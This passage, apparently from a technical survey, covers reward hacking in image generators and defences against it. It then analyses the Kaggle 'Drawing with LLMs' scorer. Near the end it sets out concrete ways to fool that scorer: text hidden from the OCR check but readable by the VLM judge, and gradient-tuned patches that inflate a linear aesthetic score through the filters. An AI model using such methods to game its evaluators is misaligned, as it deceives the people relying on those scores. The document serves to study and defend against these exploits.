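Here R is the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is low when references score near 1 and generated pictures score near 0. Meanwhile, the generator trains to raise R for its own pictures, so the two objectives conflict, as in a generative adversarial network.

Mao and colleagues used this method with PickScore, retraining only the last two layers of its image encoder. They also built a reward from the vision model DINO by adding a small classifier that learns to tell reference images from generated ones. OCR accuracy follows a fixed rule and can't be trained, so they added a second reward to it, the generated image's CLIP similarity to a reference image.

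The main comparison was with *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO to flow-matching generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Experts chose the better picture for 100 prompts per comparison, with three experts on each pair:

| Reward for the new method | Compared with | Quality judged | New method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | *Flow-GRPO* with PickScore | image quality | 70.0% |
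| PickScore, retrained | untrained SD3 | aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINO classifier | untrained SD3 | aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO classifier | *Flow-GRPO* with PickScore | image quality | 93.5% |
| OCR and similarity to references | *Flow-GRPO* with OCR | aesthetics | 85.3% |

With 100 prompts, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so these preferences are clear. The 85.3% isn't evidence for retraining, because the OCR reward stayed fixed. The method also did almost as well as *Flow-GRPO* on the original score, raising PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, compared with 22.82 for *Flow-GRPO*.

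Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Training on PickScore still tends to reduce image quality relative to untrained SD3, and training on OCR accuracy reduces aesthetic quality somewhat. They also report that the generated pictures scored higher than the references throughout training, so the retrained reward apparently never caught up with the generator. They present the higher scores as successful learning, but by their own criterion these may also be a sign of reward hacking.

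The references also define what counts as good. If Qwen-Image often draws turtles with five legs, the references give the reward no basis for penalising them. The DINO classifier also doesn't take the prompt as input, so a realistic picture of five turtles could score as well as one of six, whichever number the prompt specified. Training with the classifier still raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, perhaps because the references followed their prompts better than SD3's pictures did. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that an evaluator and a generator that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

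The extra cost is moderate. The references need to be drawn only once, and 200 of them gave the same DINO similarity as 1,000.

### Adding checks for known exploits

Ban and colleagues audited a trained generator for exploits, then added checks for them to the reward. They first trained FLUX.2-dev using only predicted preference and the two sets of yes/no questions as the reward. They then examined 205 failures of the best generator and found two recurring exploits. Some pictures contained unrequested garbled text, such as nonsense words on a napkin. Others looked like photographs although the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

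The judge can find garbled text by looking at a single picture. It checks for misspelled or meaningless writing and for text repeated by mistake. These are generally errors regardless of what the generator drew before.

The drift towards photographs has no such fixed limit. Many illustrations have realistic shading, so it is hard for the judge to tell from one picture whether there is too much. The second check therefore also shows the judge a picture that the frozen starting generator made from the same prompt, and the judge picks the more photorealistic of the two. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours one position. However, if the starting generator also failed to produce the storybook style, the two pictures may look equally photorealistic and the check may miss the fault.

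### A veto instead of a bonus

A check can give the generator a new target of its own. If every picture without garbled text earns a bonus, the generator can collect it with dull pictures that leave no room for writing. Ban and colleagues instead let a failed check cancel a positive preference reward:

safeguarded preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, and v is 1 if a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A garbled picture with z = 1.5 gets 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps that score. A clean picture keeps its score and gets no bonus.

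They also use a language model to decide in advance which checks fit each prompt, because photorealism, for example, is a fault in a cartoon but not in a portrait photograph. The questions about unwanted additions apply only to prompts that leave little creative freedom. A prompt for an Impressionist country road, for instance, leaves room to add flowers.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared pictures from each trained generator with those of the untrained FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. These are the trained generators' win rates in the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time. The Arena reward is the team's own preference model:

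| Alternative | Method used | Win rates with the Arena reward | Win rates with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for passing the checks | Veto for failing them | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% |
| Checks on every prompt | Checks only where they apply | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% |
| Addition questions on every prompt | Only on strict prompts | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% |
| Averaging two checkpoints of one run | Averaging runs with and without the checks | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% |

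The veto makes the clearest difference. With PickScore, the bonus even left the generator worse than before training.

The checks did not improve the overall result. With the Arena reward, the win rate was 64.2% without them and 63.5% with them. They did change where the generator did well. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with the checks and 3% without, and the two versions lost clearly to the starting generator on mostly different prompts. Because of these differences, the team averaged the two versions' weights, which gave the best win rate. In public votes, the averaged model scored 1,202 and the version without checks scored 1,190, a gap smaller than the 13-point margin of error.

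A generator trained only on yes/no questions about content had a win rate of 36.6%, and its pictures lost detail and requested style. Adding the preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator still tended to insert objects that made the requested things easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in steam from a cup of tea, it put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse probably makes the judge more likely to answer yes to a question about toys, much as nine turtles can satisfy a request for six.

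These checks would not stop the original turtle exploit. A correctly spelled "six turtles" passes the question about garbled text, and the veto cancels only the preference reward, not points earned on the content questions. For a yes/no search, the veto would have to apply to the yes-probability, and the check would have to cover any unrequested writing. ArtifactReward could supply a similar check for visible faults.

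Ban and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs and generated about 173,000 images per run. The two exploit checks add one judgment for text and two for style, plus the reference image. The team ran each setting only once, and no person checked the automatically written content questions. They tested the exploit checks only on FLUX.2-dev, because they saw no clear hacking when training Ideogram-4. Ideogram-4's text rendering did get worse, so they gave it an OCR reward instead.

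### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) addresses a weakness in how GRPO turns scores into advantages. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so four turtle pictures that score 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get the same advantages as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then gives as much weight to a difference of 0.001 as to one of 0.2. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage and links it to reward hacking, since the tiny differences may only reflect a bias of the reward model. In its experiments, training on HPSv2 scores produced oversaturated colours.

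The remedy is to have a preference model compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's win rate as its reward:

win rate of picture i = wins against the other pictures / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of pictures in the group. The reward now depends only on which picture is better, not on the size of the original score gap. *Pref-GRPO* argues that this makes the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations and badly calibrated scores, and that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only reduce the problem.

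Comparisons help most when the judge's preference between two similar pictures is close to random, because random wins cancel out over many groups. But they can make a consistent bias worse, because a judge that always prefers the more colourful picture will choose it however small the difference. Khan and colleagues found that VLMs comparing two equally good pictures usually preferred one of them, so the judge should at least be able to declare a tie.

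Win rates only compare an image with the other candidates, so a best-of-N search still needs a yes/no threshold in case every candidate is wrong. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of images. Scoring 24 images one at a time takes 24 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Penalising distance from the starting generator

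Trainers can leave the judge alone and limit how much the generator changes. *LaDi-RL* (2026) writes out the objective that *Flow-GRPO* maximises. For each picture and denoising step, it is:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

A is the picture's advantage. The ratio ρ compares the probability of a step under the current generator with its probability under the version that generated the picture. Clipping ρ to a narrow range removes the incentive for very large updates. KL is the divergence between the current generator and the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

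The divergence is easy to compute because both generators predict a normal distribution with the same spread at each step:

KL for one step = ‖x_current − x_start‖² / (2σ²Δt)

The numerator is the squared distance between the two predicted means, and σ²Δt is the variance of the noise added in that step. The main overhead is running the starting generator alongside the current one.

*Flow-GRPO* tests three rewards with and without the penalty. With GenEval as the reward, training reached 0.95 either way, but all five other measures of quality and preference were higher with the penalty. With OCR accuracy, the penalty lowered the reward only from 0.93 to 0.92, and all five were again higher. With PickScore, the other measures changed little, and the penalty mainly helped by keeping the pictures varied.

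Mao and colleagues found that the penalty lowered scores much more than *Flow-GRPO* reported. In their test, PickScore reached 21.84 with the penalty and 22.78 with the retrained reward, while OCR accuracy reached 0.80 and 0.91, respectively. They say that a large β blocks improvement and a small one doesn't prevent hacking. The difference between the papers may come from tuning, since *Flow-GRPO* adjusts β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. A lower PickScore also doesn't necessarily mean worse images if the extra points came from exploiting the metric.

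The penalty cannot tell a cheat from an improvement. Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, give the distribution that a reward with this penalty aims for, written here for whole pictures:

p_new(x) ∝ p_start(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Suppose a captioned cheat is 1,000 times rarer than a true picture and scores 1.0, while the true picture scores 0.6. At β = 0.1, the cheat is still 18 times rarer after training. At β = 0.05, it is three times as common as the true picture. The penalty is therefore a poor defence against captions if the generator already writes them often.

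A more efficient training method can worsen reward hacking. Ou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with GRPO and with their own method, which aims for the same distribution. GRPO raised the HPSv2 score from 0.237 to 0.268, and the highest-reward variant of their method raised it to 0.282. But the measure of variety fell from 0.439 to 0.322 with GRPO and to 0.292 with their variant. They conclude that both methods are vulnerable to reward hacking. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces the clipping of ρ with a mask based on the exact divergence and reports less loss of image quality than *Flow-GRPO*.

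### Stopping sooner

The simplest limit is to search less. In the earlier turtle calculation, cutting N from 1,000 to 150 raised the share of true winners from 37% to 82% and saved most of the computing time. The equivalent in training is early stopping, in which the trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, tests each with a held-out measure, and keeps the best.

Early stopping helps only if the generator improves before it gets worse. When Ban and colleagues trained on PickScore alone, the generator was already losing to the version from before this training at the first checkpoint they tested. With the Arena reward alone, the best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons, but it was already less faithful to the prompt than the generator was at the start. None of those checkpoints was a clear improvement, so the reward had to change.

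Ba and colleagues criticise early stopping because it halts training before a collapse without removing the cause. A stopping point also applies to the whole generator, although some prompts may go wrong much earlier than others.

### A separate target for each prompt

Their causal account begins with the fact that prompts have different reward ceilings. The best honest picture for one prompt may score 0.95 and for another 0.80. Many methods nevertheless minimise the same kind of loss for every prompt:

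loss = C − weighted sum of the rewards

The target C is the same constant everywhere. Ba and colleagues argue that if C lies above a prompt's ceiling, training pushes the score past what good pictures can reach, so the generator takes shortcuts. Taken literally, this explanation has a gap, because C is a constant and changing it doesn't change the gradient. The argument makes more sense as a criticism of maximising without a limit, since this loss keeps rewarding higher scores even when the picture itself can't be improved.

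They also blame weak reward models. On human preference data, CLIP predicted people's choices with 60% accuracy and HPS with 73%, while ICT and HP reached about 88%. They had developed ICT, HP and one of the two test collections earlier, so their ranking of the four models is less independent than it looks.

Their remedy gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator draws 50 pictures per prompt, and all four reward models score them. A picture belongs to the Pareto frontier if no other picture is at least as good on every reward and better on one. For example, with two rewards, pictures scoring (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8) are both on the frontier, while one scoring (0.6, 0.5) is not. Training then moves pictures below the frontier towards it, using optimal transport to match them to frontier points in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between their scores.

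Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also looks for signs of collapse, using examples of how each reward model typically fails. If it finds any, the program removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. It removed HPS at step 200 because of oversaturation and stripes, and CLIP at step 600 because of blurred texture. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. The average rewards gave no clear warning. On one prompt, the HPS score was falling when experts first saw HPS-related damage.

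Once only ICT and HP remained, training switched to frontiers built from newly generated pictures. At the end, 48.0% of the pictures beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for the best baseline. On all four rewards, 17.1% beat the original generator's, compared with 13.7% for the best baseline, so most pictures still got worse on at least one reward.

Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original generator in 76.3% of cases, to training on a weighted sum of rewards in 79.6%, and to training on HP alone in 61.3%. The comparison used each alternative's best checkpoint, so these gains go beyond what well-timed stopping had achieved. The new method also depends on stopping early, one reward at a time.

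The frontier calculation took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer. Like gradient ascent, the method needs the reward models' weights. Its main weakness for the turtle search is that the program builds the frontier from scores, so if one of the 50 pictures has a caption that gets high scores, that picture becomes a target and training moves other pictures towards it.

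### Choosing the first remedy

The table gives a reasonable first step for each audit result. These steps follow from the evidence above, but no study has compared all of them on the same search.

| What the audit finds | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Covering the text changes yes to no | Cover text before judging, or veto unrequested writing |
| A person also says yes to the question as worded | Rewrite the question |
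| A slight blur or crop changes the answer | Stop following the judge's gradients and return to best-of-N |
| The judge miscounts, with no sign of an exploit | Use a better judge for the count |
| A judge from another model family rejects many winners | Require a yes from both judges |
| The style drifts during training | Compare with the frozen generator and veto the drift |
| Visible faults don't lower the score | Add a check for faults |
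| Tiny score differences drive the training | Compare pictures in pairs, with ties allowed |
| The winners all look alike | Raise the divergence penalty or reduce N |
| The score rises but the held-out measure falls | Go back to the last good checkpoint or a smaller N |

A check used in the search can't also be used to audit the results. If an image must pass the second judge to win, every winner will have passed it, including images that exploit both judges. Ba and colleagues' figure of 48.0% has the same problem because it comes from the two rewards that guided the end of training, so their human comparisons are better evidence.

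A check used to choose a checkpoint is no longer independent, even if the generator never trained on it. Ban and colleagues selected their checkpoints using Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts they report, so those win rates are probably a little too high. The final model's win rate was 66.0% with Gemini as the judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts not used in training or selection, it won 60.1%. A user who plans to repair a search should therefore set aside one judge and a group of requests at the start, and have people label a fresh sample of winners after the last repair.

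## A scored competition with defences built in

In 2025 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one called "Drawing with LLMs". Its scorer filtered each picture before passing it to two models, combined their results, and penalised writing in the picture. Entrants were competing for places on a leaderboard, so they had a strong reason to look for gaps in these defences. Public copies of the scoring code exist.

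An entry was a program that received a short description and returned a drawing in the graphics language SVG. *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning* (Ansah, 2025) describes one entrant's attempt, with prompts such as "Purple pyramids spiraling around a bronze cone", and lists the technical constraints. A drawing could be at most 10,000 bytes and could use only approved SVG elements and attributes. It could not contain pixel data or load external resources. The program had five minutes per drawing and nine hours in total.

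The size limit was probably a stronger defence against adversarial images than intended. One coloured square takes about 40 bytes of SVG, so a file has room for about 250 of them, far fewer than the 147,456 pixels in the scorer's picture. The time limit also rules out a long search for each drawing. At half a second per judgment, the speed Riise and colleagues reported for LLaVA-OneVision, five minutes is enough for 600 judgments, while SPOOF used 50,000 queries. But the time limit doesn't apply before the program is submitted, so an entrant could spend longer beforehand developing an attack that works on many drawings.

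### From answers to a score

The judge was the 10-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, an open VLM from Google. It answered multiple-choice questions that the entrant's program didn't receive. A sample drawing in the code comes with the questions "Is there a red circle?" (yes or no) and "What shape is present?" (a choice of four shapes).

Each answer option has a letter, and the code keeps only those letters as possible next tokens. It applies softmax to their scores and takes the probability of the correct letter. The average of this probability over all questions about a drawing is v. If a drawing has two questions and the judge gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.92 and 0.70, v is 0.81.

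The lettered answers don't include "I can't tell". If the judge guessed evenly among them, an uninformative drawing would still score 0.50 on the first question and 0.25 on the second.

An aesthetic predictor supplies the second number, a. It rates the picture on a scale of about ten points without seeing the description, and the code divides the rating by ten, so 6.4 becomes 0.64. The two numbers then go into this formula:

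combined score = 1.25 × v × a / (0.25 × v + a)

For v = 0.81 and a = 0.64, this gives 0.648 / 0.8425, or about 0.77. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which is easier to see in another form:

1 / combined score = 0.8/v + 0.2/a

The answers have four times the weight of the appeal, and a low value pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average, so a picture can't win on beauty alone. A beautiful but irrelevant picture with v = 0.25 and a = 0.90 gets 0.29, while an ordinary average with the same weights would give it 0.38.

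It can still decide between two drawings that both answer the questions well. At v = 0.81, raising a from 0.50 to 0.70 lifts the combined score from 0.72 to 0.79. An entrant with a = 0.50 would have to raise v to 0.92 to gain as much from the answers alone, and if that is hard, they have good reason to work on a instead.

### The penalty for writing

Written words can sway a VLM, as the turtle caption swayed LLaVA, so the scorer also asks PaliGemma 2 to transcribe any text in the drawing. It counts the characters in the transcript, including spaces, and multiplies the combined score by a factor that depends on this number n:

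OCR factor = min(1, e^(4−n))

| Characters read | Example | OCR factor | Final score if the combined score is 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "six" | 1 | 0.77 |
| 4 | "taxi" | 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | "seven" | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 6 | "turtle" | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 11 | "six turtles" | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |

This is a strong defence against a plain caption, because a factor of 0.0009 leaves almost no score even when every answer is perfect. The penalty doesn't depend on correct spelling, so "sixx ttutttas" would be penalised even more than the correct words, provided PaliGemma 2 read it at full length. Like Ban and colleagues' veto, the penalty gives no bonus to pictures that pass.

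The four free characters probably protect honest drawings in which the model mistakes a circle for the letter O. But they also leave a gap in the defence, with enough room for "six", "cat" or "yes", or for the word "taxi" that Westerhoff and colleagues put beside a clock. An entrant could test at home whether such a short word would sway PaliGemma 2.

The penalty also depends on what the model transcribes rather than what a person can read. If the transcript stops after two characters, the factor is 1 even if a full sentence follows in the image. An entrant who has the model's weights can search for marks that make it stop early. A cruder method is to put one clear letter in a corner and hope the model reads only that.

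### The filters

Before PaliGemma 2 answers the questions, the picture goes through six steps, which a comment in the code calls defences. The aesthetic predictor gets the same filtered picture.

| Step | What it mainly removes |
|---|---|
| Random crop of up to 3% at each edge, then resizing | Patterns that need an exact position |
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | Faint, fine detail |
| Median filter over 9 by 9 pixels | Specks and thin lines |
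| Low-pass filter | Patterns that repeat more often than every four pixels |
| Bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour | Faint texture inside an area, but not its edges |
| JPEG compression at quality 92 | Some of the fine detail that remains |

The median filter is the most drastic. It replaces each colour value with the middle of the 81 values in the surrounding square, so a mark on a plain background survives only where it fills at least 41 of them. A straight vertical line four pixels wide fills 36 and disappears, while one five pixels wide fills 45 and stays. An isolated square must be at least seven pixels wide to leave any trace.

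An adversarial change spread thinly over the whole picture is unlikely to survive the filters unless the search took them into account. Large shapes with clear edges, including large letters, pass almost unchanged, and an SVG drawing normally consists of such shapes. The filters are therefore strongest against very fine patterns, which the 10,000-byte limit already made hard to draw.

### Text that the judge sees more clearly than the OCR

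The code starts from the original picture again for the transcript. It crops up to 5% at each edge and compresses the result once, at JPEG quality 90, but skips the median, low-pass and bilateral filters. The judge and the text check therefore receive different versions of the same picture.

This difference makes the defence stricter than it needs to be for small, thin lettering. The median filter erases the strokes before the image reaches the judge, but the OCR may still read them and trigger the penalty, even though the text can't help the entrant.

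The opposite problem can occur with large lettering covered in fine clutter. Suppose someone draws "six turtles" in thick strokes and crosses them with lines three pixels wide. The lines stay in the OCR's version and may make the words unreadable. In the judge's version, the median filter that protects against noise removes most of the lines and leaves fairly clean letters, so the judge can read the caption.

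This follows from the code, but the code doesn't show that anyone won this way. In *SVG Diffusion*, the notes to the fourth-placed entry, clarkkev says the entrants in first and second place worked out how to hide text in their drawings. This is a rival's one-line account, and it fits several methods. The entrants may have used the difference between the two versions, lettering that PaliGemma 2 can't transcribe in either version, or something else.

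Hidden text can raise an entrant's average score even if the OCR sometimes reads it. In a constructed example, it raises v from 0.81 to 0.97 while a stays at 0.64, so the combined score rises from 0.77 to 0.88. If the OCR reads the whole caption, the drawing scores almost zero, but the average still rises as long as this happens in fewer than one drawing in eight. An entrant can estimate the rate in advance by running the public scorer on many drawings.

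Running the OCR on both versions and using the longer transcript would close the gap between them, but would require one more call to the model. It wouldn't help with lettering that PaliGemma 2 fails to transcribe in either version but still uses when it answers questions. The organisers would need a separate text detector for that.

### Raising the aesthetic score

The aesthetic predictor is an easier target than the judge. The code scales CLIP's vector for the picture to length one, and five layers turn it into a rating. No nonlinear function separates these layers, so together they amount to a single linear one:

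a = (w · u + b) / 10

Here u is the picture's vector, and w and b are fixed, so the same direction w raises the rating for every picture and description. An entrant can therefore tune one small patch of colours on many drawings at once and add it to each new drawing. If the patch works on most drawings, the entrant doesn't need to search for one during the five minutes.

The rating is also a doubtful measure of SVG drawings. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) reports that CLIP-based rewards, including an aesthetic one, were not effective for training a model to draw SVGs from text. The paper attributes this to drawings made of rectangles, spirals and curves looking too unlike the natural images CLIP was trained on. It instead used a VLM judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether the drawing matched the prompt. This isn't direct evidence of hacking,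 since a reward can be a poor guide without being easy to exploit. But if the rating is only weakly related to a drawing's quality, an entrant can probably raise it without improving the drawing.

The filters complicate the tuning without preventing it. To follow the gradient, the entrant has to calculate how each colour in the patch affects the rating after filtering:

1. Cropping, resizing and the low-pass filter mostly compute weighted sums of pixels, so gradients pass through them easily.
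2. The median filter copies one value from each neighbourhood, and the gradient can go back to the pixel that supplied it.
3. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives a slope of zero almost everywhere. A common workaround is a copy of the filter that rounds as usual when it computes the picture but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.
4. Random cropping changes the result from one run to the next, so the entrant averages the gradient over many crops.

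The filters then no longer protect against the search. Keeping the exact filters secret, or choosing different ones at random for each drawing, would make such a patch less reliable, though it could still work if it survives most of the filters.

The patch must not lower the answer probability, v, too far. If it raises a from 0.64 to 0.74, it still improves the score as long as v stays above about 0.78, which allows a drop of three points. A corner is the natural place for the patch because most descriptions concern the middle of the scene. The crop removes at most 11 of the picture's 384 pixels from each edge, so most of a 60-pixel-wide patch would remain.

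The harmonic mean limits how much the attack can raise the combined score. At v = 0.81, even a = 1 gives only 0.84. The code doesn't cap a at 1, but no value of a can lift the combined score above 1.25 × v. The attack can still be useful, since small differences can decide places on a leaderboard. According to clarkkev, the entrants in third and fifth place found ways to optimise the aesthetic score directly, though the report doesn't establish that they used patches.

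### Training and refinement without an attack

The fourth-placed entry shows how much an entrant could optimise without hiding anything. clarkkev fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DRaFT to produce pictures in a clean, SVG-like style. DRaFT sends the gradient of a reward back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. A program then converted each picture into a rough SVG, and diffvg refined it.

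Diffvg is a differentiable rasteriser, a program that turns shapes into pixels and can also calculate how each pixel would change if a shape moved or changed colour. The refinement can use this to bring the drawing closer to the generated picture:

new shapes = shapes − η × gradient of the difference between drawing and picture

Here η is the step size. An attack on the aesthetic score could use the same tool and almost the same line:

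new shapes = shapes + η × gradient of a after filtering

An optimizer can raise a drawing's rating by making it look more like the requested scene, or by making changes that raise the rating whether or not the drawing improves. Both methods follow gradients, and both may change only a few shapes. Using gradients, or even training on the official metric, is therefore a poor test for cheating. A better test is whether the higher score comes from a better drawing.

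Ansah's entry had a different problem, because the model could exploit Ansah's own training reward. Ansah trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, a language model that writes code, with GRPO and gave it up to 1 point for the correct tags in its output, 0.5 for the right format, 0.5 for staying within 10,000 bytes, and 1 for starting and ending the SVG correctly. The drawing's similarity to the prompt, measured with BLIP, added at most 1 more point. An empty but valid SVG in the right format could therefore earn 3 of the 4 possible points.

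Ansah reports that the model at first found degenerate ways to raise the reward without improving its drawings, but gives no examples. Training later stabilised, and nearly all outputs met the constraints in internal tests. Since GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, the points for validity cancel out once every output earns them, leaving only similarity to improve. That may explain why the hacking was temporary. The paper gives no competition score, so it doesn't show how good the final drawings were.

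### What the rules allowed

The constraints Ansah lists concern the file and the running time. None forbids optimising against the scorer, and the top two entrants apparently kept their places. Hidden lettering made of permitted shapes was valid under these constraints, though the list may not include every rule of the competition.

The purpose of the competition gives a different answer. According to the comments in the scoring code, the score measures how faithfully a drawing matches its description. By that standard, some permitted methods are exploits:

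| Method | Under the listed constraints | Judged by fidelity to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several candidates and keep the one the public judge prefers | Permitted | Legitimate if the winner really is a better match |
| Train a generator to draw clean, simple shapes | Permitted | Legitimate |
| Move shapes to match a picture of the scene | Permitted | Legitimate |
| Add a patch that only raises the aesthetic score | Permitted | Exploit |
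| Hide words that the judge reads and the OCR misses | Permitted | Exploit |
| Embed a photograph of the scene as pixel data | Forbidden | Faithful, but not a vector drawing |

The last row is the reverse of the two above it, because an entrant could break the rules and still submit a picture that matches the description.

clarkkev puts the word "attack" in quotation marks when describing the other four entries in the top five. That is fair to the entrants, who had to maximise a published number and had no customer to satisfy. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the leaderboard to choose a drawing program. An entry with hidden text may also draw very well, and the final ranking can't show how many of its points came from the drawing. Rescoring the top entries with their patches and hidden letters removed would show that, and so would asking people to compare the drawings without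 seeing the scores.
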